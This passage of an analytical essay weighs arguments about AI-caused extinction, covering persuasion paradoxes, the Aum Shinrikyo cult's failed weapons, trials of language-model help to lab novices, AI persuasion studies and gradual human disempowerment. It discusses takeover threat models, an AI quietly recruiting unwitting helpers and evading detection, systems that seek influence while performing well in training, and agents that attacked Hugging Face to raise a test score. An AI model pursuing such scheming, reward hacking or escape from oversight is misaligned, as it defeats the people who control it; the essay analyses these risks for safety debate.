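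One common reply is that nobody can test a claim about extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true. People would not wait for a large asteroid to hit the Earth before believing that one could kill them. The comparison is imperfect, because astronomers can measure an asteroid's path and physicists understand what an impact does. Andreessen could say he was asking for that kind of evidence.

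Yudkowsky gave a better reply in a 2008 essay, where he argued that calling Kasparov a strong player is a testable claim even if nobody can predict his moves, because it implies that he will win. We could similarly test beliefs about an AI's strategic skill by having it compete against people in tasks that gradually become more like real conflicts. It might negotiate with experts, or defend a simulated company against them, while starting with fewer resources. The doom argument would be weaker if systems that far surpassed people on other measures kept losing these contests, and stronger if they kept winning from worse and worse positions.

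Other parts of the argument are testable too, including the claims that AIs will seek resources and that training gives people little control over their goals. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, offer some evidence that the debate is mostly about testable claims like these. They used several language models to extract the reasoning behind Lex Fridman podcast guests' opinions on AI. On existential risk, the models classified optimistic and pessimistic conclusions as contradictory in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. The disagreements came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes, and less from different values.

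The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree that extinction is unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do. They disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from failures. Evidence about growth is accumulating, but it is much harder to get evidence about whether people could recover from a failure that has never happened.

The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore fair against someone who answers every objection by saying that a superintelligence would think of something, but not against someone who predicts what AI systems should be able to do on the way to superintelligence and accepts the results. A sceptic who rejects each proposed route to destruction as unrealistic, and then treats the lack of an accepted route as proof of safety, also holds a position that no argument could change.

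### Nielsen's three persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen describes three reasons why it is hard to make a strong case about extinction from AI, whichever side is right. He calls them persuasion paradoxes.

According to the first, the most persuasive argument for the danger would be a detailed and convincing route to disaster, but publishing one would be dangerous. If someone discovered an easy way to make a devastating weapon, publishing complete instructions would prove the danger was real but might also cause the disaster. Even filling in a few missing steps could help someone build the weapon. Nielsen recently heard an investor in AI complain that people who fear doom never describe in convincing detail how it would happen. He understood the frustration but thought the vagueness was something "to celebrate and preserve".

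The second paradox is that a strong enough warning may prevent what it predicts. If someone in the early 1940s had found a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would ignite the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build them. Nielsen sees a milder version in climate change, where better knowledge of the danger has helped drive investment in renewable energy. After a successful warning, people may think the danger was never real. If nobody ever makes mirror bacteria, we may never learn whether the scientists who warned about them were right.

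The third is close to Vinge's wall. If people can describe a route in detail, devising it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. So if defenders of the doom argument describe a route, a sceptic can say that people could already have followed it and that AI adds nothing. If they say that only a superintelligence could find the route, the sceptic can say that they have described nothing.

The first reply is hasty, because a person may be able to write down a plan that only a superhuman system could carry out. Anyone can plan to win a sprint by running faster than everyone else, but few can do it. An AI might carry out a simple plan by running many copies of itself day and night. The second reply is a fair demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that the route is impossible.

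The paradoxes give defenders a good excuse for not producing a convincing route, but they are not evidence that the danger is real. People who were wrong about the danger would also have no convincing route to publish, and could give the same excuse. Nielsen accepts that the paradoxes hold whether the fear is well founded or "total baloney". They reduce what we can learn from the absence of a published route, whether for or against the danger.

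### How much does the absence of a convincing route prove?

The formula for a failed search can show how large this effect might be. Suppose that before looking at any proposals, someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a route exists. Let *d* be the chance that, if one does exist, people would have published a convincing account of it by now. If there is no route, assume that nobody would have published a convincing account. After finding none, the person should think that the chance of a route is

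0.3(1 − *d*) / (0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.7)

The numerator is the chance that a route exists and nobody has published it. The denominator is that chance plus the 70 percent chance that there is no route. If *d* is 0.5, the result is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18 percent.

The 30 percent is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure. The table therefore includes two other starting points.

| Chance that people would have published an existing route (*d*) | Starting at 5% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 80% |
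|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 28% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 18% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 4% | 29% |

Even if *d* is 0.9, a person who started at 80 percent would still have plenty to worry about. The human version of the dismissal therefore works only if *d* is high and the starting chance is not too high, and sceptics seldom argue for either.

Several things have to go right for people to publish a convincing route. Someone has to find it, decide to make it public, and persuade others that it would work. As a made-up example, give these steps chances of 60, 50 and 70 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Then

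*d* = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

and a starting chance of 30 percent falls only to about 25 percent.

The chance of finding a route depends partly on effort. RAND's search involved only three researchers and three threats. More people have certainly thought about the subject informally, but many repeated the same few scenarios. A search by specialists from many fields would have a better chance, as the mirror-bacteria warning suggests.

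Secrecy also lowers *d*, for the reason given in Nielsen's first paradox. He says the lack of a detailed scenario would be a reasonable argument against the danger of meteor strikes or natural pandemics, but he finds it less compelling for AI. Still, *d* is probably not zero, because writers have published many partial scenarios, and some people would publish a complete one carelessly or to get attention.

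Human limits could matter more than either effort or secrecy. Suppose that if a route exists, there is an even chance that humans are unable to find it. Then *d* cannot be higher than 0.5, however many experts search and however open they are. A failed search could lower the chance that a route exists from 30 percent to about 18 percent, but no further. Someone who thinks humans could find all the likely routes would not set this limit.

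People cannot choose these numbers just to reach the answer they prefer. If the only reason to start at 30 percent is that people once thought they knew a plausible route, and that route turns out not to work, the starting figure should fall as well. Defenders who say that a superintelligence would use a method beyond human understanding need another reason to think such a method exists. Recipes for ruin would be one reason, but nobody knows whether nature permits them.

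People could raise *d* without publishing anything dangerous. A group of specialists with enough time and money could search in private and report only whether they had found a route that convinced them. Before the first nuclear test, physicists at Los Alamos secretly examined whether it could ignite the atmosphere, and others could check their reasoning later. The specialists could likewise often publish a finding that no route exists. If they did find one, the result would be harder to handle, because outsiders would have to trust the group's word and would learn from the announcement alone that the search was worth making.

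## Aum Shinrikyo and laboratory trials: the distance from plan to execution

Even if specialists found a convincing plan, a person or an AI would still have to carry it out. A sceptic can therefore accept that machines plan well and still think the danger is small, because carrying out a plan is harder than devising one.

Simple arithmetic supports this position. Suppose a project's chance of success is the chance that its plan is sound multiplied by the chance that people can carry out a sound plan. With made-up values of 50 percent and 1 percent, the project has a 0.5 percent chance of success. A planner that never made a mistake would raise this only to 1 percent. Making execution ten times as likely to succeed would raise it to 5 percent.

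The calculation assumes that better planning doesn't improve the chance of successful execution, which is doubtful. A good planner chooses a plan that the available people can manage, and revises it when a step goes wrong. If the perfect planner also raised the chance of successful execution from 1 to 10 percent, the project would succeed 10 percent of the time, twenty times as often as at first. The sceptic's position therefore depends on how much good advice helps people carry out difficult practical tasks.

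### A wealthy sect that wanted the apocalypse

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that his followers might avert, and later one that only they would survive. In 1990 the sect spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes. Its leaders then decided to bring about the apocalypse themselves.

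Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that by 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Bleek calls the programme the most extensive that any non-state group was known to have run.

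The sect was imaginative too, and it considered several weapons that it never built. Its members were fascinated by plasma guns and by mirrors several miles wide that would float in space and reflect the sun's rays. Several of them visited Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia to read about machines that cause earthquakes. The sect also bought land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium for nuclear weapons.

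Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological programmes were more realistic. The group seriously pursued two biological agents and, on several occasions between 1990 and 1993, released what it had made. As far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed no one. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves reported no ill effects.

The sect did more damage with chemicals. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo underground. In *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, Zanders gives the toll as thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. The attack was terrible, but it fell far short of the apocalypse Asahara wanted. Nielsen cites the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that police raids found enough sarin to kill over four million people. Presumably that many would die only under ideal conditions, which are very different from those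 of a real attack.

### Why the biological attacks failed

Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and his colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. They interviewed leading members of the sect, some of them in prison and on death row. Their report, *Aum Shinrikyo*, came out in 2011, and the second edition (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) added new analysis. Bleek worked on the early stages of the research and draws heavily on its results.

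Aum failed partly because it was short of *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The head of the biological programme had studied viruses but had little practical experience with bacteria. At the launch of the report, Danzig said that growing bacteria in a laboratory takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

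Bad judgment also played a part. The sect's leaders had short attention spans and largely ignored technical problems. They once went ahead with an attack even though their own tests had given no sign that the product worked. Bleek thinks the sect most likely never had a dangerous organism, and that other difficulties would probably have defeated it even if it had.

Asahara concluded from these failures that American officials had exaggerated the threat of biological terrorism to trick groups like his into wasting time on it.

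After the Tokyo attack, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). No attack on the scale they feared followed. This also supports the sceptic, although it may reflect how few groups have tried as well as how hard it is to succeed.

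Aum is still only one case, and a strange one. Bleek attributes its failure as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of biological weapons, and warns that a later group might be less inept. CNAS noted in announcing the report that Danzig and his co-authors compared the situation to Russian roulette, where many chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

The implications for AI also depend on why the sect failed. A competent adviser might have talked it out of its science fiction and pointed out that its own tests were discouraging. Nielsen worries about this kind of help, writing that a superintelligence may "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence". But laboratory work takes practical skill as well as good judgment, and it isn't obvious that anyone can learn that skill from a conversation with a machine.

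### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

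Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks.

| Result | With models | Internet only |
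|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of people with models and 12 percent of those without to finish it, so they overestimated both completion rates and how much the models would help.

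The models did seem to help a little with individual tasks. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have been a moderate handicap, though the researchers put the chance of some benefit at about 85 percent. People with models also got further before they failed, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

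The participants' impressions fit the idea that text is a poor substitute for practice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, participants who had models came to think less of them, while those without them increasingly believed that models would have helped.

This is good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers calculated that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time. The trial may also have been easier than a real project, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials and never had to combine the tasks into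 one continuous process.

The results are even weaker evidence about experts, because a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which the novices often could not do. The models have also changed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic considers older models such as Claude Opus 4, which was used in the trial, too weak to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but no longer believes this of its newer models.

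### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger, which roughly separate execution from imagination. A model with *CB-1* capabilities can help people make existing weapons, which requires no imagination from the model, while one with *CB-2* capabilities can help them develop new ones.

*CB Threat Models*, part of an unofficial summary of the documents for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the second threshold in more detail. To reach it, a model would have to significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, with weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic has since changed the threshold, according to its August 2026 *Risk Report*, so it may have judged later models by a somewhat different standard.

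In September 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 above the first threshold and below the second. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, its results differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, and it shared several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

The summary for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, describes similar weaknesses. More than a dozen experts tested it and gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4. According to *Section 2*, they saw it as a "force multiplier" that saved meaningful time but did not consistently offer new insights. It was poor at distinguishing workable approaches from unworkable ones and tended to suggest complicated solutions over practical ones. In a separate trial of plans for a biological catastrophe, no plan that drew heavily on the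 model seemed likely to succeed.

The testers found models lacking in something very like imagination, and Anthropic relied on such findings when it judged that the models could not help much with novel weapons. This is the best support current systems give to the claim that machines lack the imagination to plan destruction. But the models' main weakness seems to be in judging ideas, as with the research proposals that sounded exciting but proved disappointing when someone tried them. It is also a weakness of particular models, while Adjaoute's argument requires a weakness that machines will always have.

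The margin may already be narrowing. In June 2026 Anthropic classified Mythos 5 as below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of its system card. The company thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

These judgments come from the company that sells the models, and outsiders can't easily check them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, notes that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depends mostly on human testers, who found that the model failed to provide strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice. Human testing is probably the only way to assess these qualities now, because nobody has an automatic scorer for good judgment. Relying on testers also means that the boundary depends on which experts the company asks and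 how hard they try.

### Three barriers to discovery

Nielsen describes three barriers that can stand between a superintelligence and a new discovery. We can use them to work out what a much better planner could change.

The *intellectual barrier* is the difficulty of having the right thought. Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but very hard to find, and Nielsen expects even a superintelligence to struggle with a few of them. Better planning lowers this barrier most directly. Machines overcame it in 2026 when they proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove.

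The *resource barrier* is the cost of equipment and materials. The physicists who searched for the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted decades earlier, were very clever but still had to build an enormous accelerator. Intelligence helped them build better detectors, which presumably saved money. It can also help to raise money, and Nielsen jokes about a hedge fund set up to pay for the next accelerator. A good planner could therefore lower this barrier but would still need some equipment.

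The *experimental barrier* is the need to learn by experiment what nobody can deduce. Nielsen once wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have arrived at nuclear weapons by reasoning alone, because it would have needed many experiments before they even seemed plausible. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the sun was a sufficient clue. Nobody in 1800 could explain what kept it burning, and a century earlier Isaac Newton had resorted to suggesting that angels pushed comets into it. A very intelligent observer might have inferred that matter could release far more energy than any fire.

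Branwen's example shows that a good thinker can learn more from each observation and so would need fewer experiments. But someone can suspect that a huge explosion is possible and still be far from knowing how to cause one. Before physicists could produce a nuclear chain reaction, someone had to discover that uranium can split.

Nielsen's scheme is about discovery, but Aum was trying to repeat things that others had already done. The sect had plenty of money and failed largely because it lacked skill and care. A sceptic could therefore add skill to the scheme as a fourth barrier, which the novices in the laboratory trial also met. Planning lowers that barrier only if the planner can explain what to do to someone who can then do it, or can find someone who already has the skill.

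### Could an AI recruit the people it needs?

Defenders of the doom argument can reply that an AI without hands can persuade or pay people to do the physical work. For the same reason, RAND's researchers listed persuasion among the abilities an AI would need.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI could do the persuading. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000.

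The AI still did better than every group of humans. The table shows the difference in how far each side moved people's opinions.

| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI slowed to human speed and length | 0.0 |

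The last row suggests that the AI's advantage came from its speed and the length of its replies. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made it write at a human pace and length, it only drew with the coached debaters. But a draw with some of the world's best debaters is not very reassuring, since an AI can hold thousands of conversations at the same time.

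In the last experiment, the AI influenced people's actions as well as their opinions. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children. An AI that can raise money this well has one way to overcome the resource barrier.

Recruiting people for mass murder is much harder than persuading them to support a policy or give to a well-known charity, which are legal and require little sacrifice. The conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes, while Asahara needed years to build a circle of followers who would kill for him. Bleek describes how each crime bound them more closely to the sect, because participants could not easily leave. The persuasion study does not show that an AI could create that kind of loyalty.

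An AI might not need helpers who know its plan. Only about a dozen members of Aum's inner circle carried out its attacks themselves. Many others assisted, probably often without knowing what they were working on. An AI could similarly pay people for work whose purpose they didn't understand, which would take only ordinary persuasion. The difficulty would be getting skilled people to do a large amount of this work without any of them becoming suspicious.

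### Delay and detection

The sceptic's answer is that every helper and every experiment costs time and creates another chance of discovery. As a made-up example, suppose that each helper has an independent 3 percent chance of noticing something wrong and getting the authorities to act. The chance that a project with 40 helpers stays secret is

0.97^40 = 0.30

or 30 percent. With 100 helpers it is about 5 percent. Any project that needed a large workforce would probably come to light.

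Anthropic's monitoring gives this answer some support. In September 2026 the company reported stopping several attempts that year by scientists to use its models for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. The scientists had tried to hide the purpose of their work, and Anthropic banned their accounts, according to The Indian Express. The company admitted that it could not always distinguish weapons research from legitimate medicine. Nobody knows how many attempts it missed, and a company can monitor only the models it runs.

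Nielsen thinks a broader version of the answer is the sceptics' best reply. On this view, society would control the equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic material and rely on the police and intelligence agencies, and AI would help the defenders too. He agrees that this will work well in the short term, but doubts whether institutions can keep adapting if AI's abilities improve in sudden jumps.

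Aum's history shows how easily outsiders can disrupt a secret project and how long one can survive. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The sect's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The biological work did not resume in earnest until 1992, more than a year later.

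Aum's first biological attacks had so little effect that the authorities never noticed them, which left the sect free to try again. Bleek describes its conduct as a long process of trial and error, with far more error than success. As this case shows, an attack can fail without alerting the people it targets, and a patient planner could learn from the failure.

The calculation about helpers also assumes that a person who notices something can get the authorities to act. In 1993 people living near one of the sect's buildings complained about a foul smell, and some birds and pets in the area apparently died. The police took samples but did not test them until after the attack on the underground.

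## Gradual disempowerment: catastrophe without a destructive plan

Some defenders of the doom argument worry about a catastrophe that nobody wants or plans, unlike the one Aum Shinrikyo's leaders wanted but could not bring about. If an unplanned catastrophe is possible, then the first premise of the machine version of the dismissal, that AI could destroy humanity only by devising a plan, is false.

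The best-known argument of this kind concerns *gradual disempowerment*, a slow loss of human influence over society as AI takes over work that people now do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that small improvements in AI could eventually make this loss effectively irreversible.

### How a state could stop needing its citizens

People influence institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible kind of influence matters too. Economies, governments and cultures have always needed people to function, so they have had to serve people's interests to some extent. A government that let its workers starve, for example, would soon lose its tax revenue and its army. AI could reduce many institutions' need for people at once.

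In a made-up example of how this might happen, a country at first gets 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages and 5 percent from taxes on AI firms.

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. Those that refuse lose customers to those that don't.
2. Taxes on wages fall to 5 percent of revenue, while taxes on AI firms rise to 70 percent. The government has as much money as before and sees no emergency.
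3. Workers lose their leverage. A strike by half of them would once have cut revenue by about 30 percent while it lasted, but now it cuts revenue by 2.5 percent. If AI firms move a tenth of their business abroad, revenue falls by 7 percent.
4. Ministers start to put cheap electricity for data centres ahead of schools, because an educated workforce no longer pays for itself.
5. The government uses AI to draft laws and run its offices, as rival countries do. It now employs fewer people who could refuse to carry out a bad order.
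6. Citizens still vote, but AI writes most of what they read about the candidates, and whoever wins faces the same budget.

Each decision is sensible for the person who makes it, and no AI involved needs to want power or foresee the outcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same process in business. Companies replace managers with AI because waiting would cost them money, "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority". They then need still more AI to keep up with the systems they already have.

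Gradual disempowerment might begin before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their output no longer reflects human values, important work could drift away from those values while people are still nominally doing it.

The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that the link between taxation and representation is so important, and adds that ordinary people already have little effective influence. He may be right about taxes, but governments also depend on people in other ways. If he is also right that people have little deliberate influence, institutions' need for them matters even more.

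### Christiano's whimper and bang

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He thought the stereotype of a malicious AI that suddenly overpowers humanity was probably wrong. In the first half of the essay, he argued that machine learning will make it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, while goals that are hard to measure will fall behind.

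For example, a campaign can find out by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help to create the society Bob wants. Police forces might similarly use AI to reduce *reported* crime, and eventually do so by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.

People would correct such problems at first. But as the systems became more complicated, the corrections would also require AI that pursued measurable goals, until human reasoning could no longer compete. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He thought there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

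The agents that attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score are a small example of a system going wrong by pursuing a measured goal. But people eventually recognised the failure and could still switch the agents off. Christiano predicts that people will lose this ability, and the incident doesn't show that they will.

The second half of his essay, about "going out with a bang", involves AI systems that seek influence. Training might produce them by accident, because a system seeking influence has a good reason to perform well in training. Such systems might make themselves useful until a war or disaster caused so many automated systems to fail that people could not recover. A sceptic who thinks machines can't work out when to stop cooperating could challenge this half, but the first half doesn't depend on that ability.

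### Extinction as a side effect

Humans have also destroyed species without planning to. Prehistoric people hunted large animals for food, and *Life After Death* explains that the loss of this prey helped drive sabretoothed cats to extinction. The hunters did not need to want the cats dead or even think about them.

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns about AI by pointing to the species people have exterminated. "Because we were smarter, they had no control," he said (Jamaica Gleaner, 2023). He fears that people could be in the same position if they lose control of society to much smarter machines.

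Blake Richards and three other AI researchers criticise this kind of comparison in Noema. They argue that superior intelligence does not determine whether one species wipes out another. In the Late Devonian period, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

This is a good objection to the idea that the smarter species naturally destroys the other. But it does not support dismissing AI doom on the grounds that machines lack imagination, because plants have no imagination and cannot plan.

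A more serious problem with the comparison to extinct species is that AI depends on people. As Noema points out, people supply AI with its electricity, chips and networks, whereas the hunters of sabretoothed cats didn't depend on the cats for anything. RAND's researchers likewise thought an AI would fail unless it could keep operating without people. Richards and his co-authors expected the path to a fully automated economy to be long, and thought each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

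Their argument is strong against predictions of a sudden near-term catastrophe but weaker against predictions of gradual disempowerment, in which people end AI's dependence on them one profitable step at a time. The main question is then whether people would use their chances to intervene.

### Would people notice and respond?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that the gradual scenarios leave out most of what people would do. He says they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. They show a society drifting towards disaster without serious opposition, although people who lose jobs or status usually organise, and their opponents organise in response.

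Jedlička also points out that people act on what they expect. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, a belief that AI is about to make people powerless could change how governments and voters treat AI. He doesn't conclude that we are safe, and he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause some of the worst disruption.

Another critic, Tom Davidson, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. He finds it hard to see how the few people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power if their AI did what they wanted. Truthful AI advisers could warn these leaders, who would be few enough to reach an agreement.

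Kulveit replied to this kind of objection in advance in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, comparing it to a shell game in which the pea always seems to be under another cup. People who study the economy expect the state to solve the problem, while others expect culture to keep the state in line. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all these institutions would need people less at the same time. In the made-up country, a voter who wants the state to restrain AI firms must rely on a government that gets 70 percent of its money from them.

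In the discussion of Davidson's essay, other defenders of the paper gave reasons why leaders might fail to cooperate. They might disagree about how to share the benefits of an agreement. A leader might also knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and rivals who refused such deals would fall behind. Having good advice available might not help, since leaders often choose bad advisers now.

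These replies explain how people's response could fail without showing that it would. Davidson wanted to know how strong the pressure to compete would be compared with people's interest in staying in charge, and the argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't include an estimate of this.

People may also struggle to tell when they need to respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect subtle losses of control until they had already ceded authority. It also calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, which researchers would need in order to measure it reliably.

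### Could people stay in charge by owning the machines?

Even if AI did all the work, people could still own the companies and computers. Suppose a country's income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. If AI replaces all the workers and earns nothing itself, the human owners receive the whole 100. Davidson suggests that if the AIs did earn wages, competition among them might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over.

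He therefore expects power to concentrate among fewer people. That could be terrible for everyone else, but it would not be loss of control in the sense used here as long as some humans could still overrule the AI.

Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes work only if a state enforces them, so people would depend more on the state while the state depended less on them. Another participant added that someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but that this would no longer be possible.

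People can also keep formal power after losing real influence. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects British taxes in the name of a king who now has very little say over them. A reader objected that this history looks more like a violent takeover than a slow drift, since Charles I was beheaded, opponents overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way knowing what might happen if they refused.

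Another commenter, taking a middle position, argued that AI that produced most of a society's culture might persuade people to give up power, as writers such as Voltaire had persuaded some aristocrats. But Voltaire had few equally witty opponents, the commenter added, whereas people could use AI to produce engaging arguments for keeping humans in charge.

Davidson concluded that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either leave a few people in power or rely on *misalignment*, where an AI's goals differ from what people want. He guessed that those two dangers were about ten times more likely than a future in which all humans lose power even though misalignment has been technically solved. He then made the best case he could for the opposite view and found it more convincing than he expected. In the scenario he described, companies stop offering truthful AI because customers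 prefer to hear that handing over control is wise.

If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment is less of a separate danger than its defenders suggest. But the argument that machines lack the imagination to plan destruction still fails, because a misaligned system doesn't need a plan to cause harm. An AI that reduces reported crime by discouraging complaints has the wrong goal, and it can do lasting damage without any idea of overthrowing humanity.

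### From lost influence to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki note that people might permanently lose any real say over the future while remaining numerous and prosperous. They also stress that depending on AI need not lead to this. The loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, which would be very difficult to establish in advance.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a further step, in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive. It doesn't explain why nobody would support them. Davidson points out that a rich automated economy could keep everyone alive very cheaply.

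One defender of the argument answered that even terrible governments have mostly avoided starving or killing a large fraction of their citizens only because they needed them. Another suggested that governments or wealthy owners who no longer needed people might prefer to spend the resources on something else, such as AIs they considered superior. Both suggestions are only possibilities. Davidson asked for examples of strong incentives to do something deadly, such as ending food production, and found the original paper too abstract to judge.

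The argument therefore makes a stronger case for permanent loss of control than for extinction, though either would count as doom.

### What is left of the dismissal

A sceptic could reply that if machines had no imagination, people might keep the jobs that require it, and with them enough leverage to make institutions serve them. This is reasonable, but it is an argument about employment rather than destructive plans. The mathematical results of 2026 also weaken it, because they show that machines can do some very original work. And a few indispensable experts might not protect everyone else. In the made-up country, the people who still had jobs paid 5 percent of the taxes.

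The human version of the objection applies more directly, since a sceptic can say that nobody has described a convincing way for gradual disempowerment to become permanent. Christiano warned that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely, even if the general danger is serious. That is a fair reason not to demand every detail, but proponents still need to describe the steps their argument depends on.

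Explaining how a state stops needing its taxpayers doesn't help anyone carry out an attack, so there is no security reason to withhold the details. Vagueness should therefore count more heavily against this argument than against one about pathogens.

Researchers could also test parts of the argument as AI spreads by tracking how much of a government's revenue comes from people's work, how often officials overrule the AI systems that advise them, and whether organisations that automate a task can later reverse the decision. The argument would be much weaker if people kept overruling and replacing AI systems even after governments stopped relying on people's taxes.
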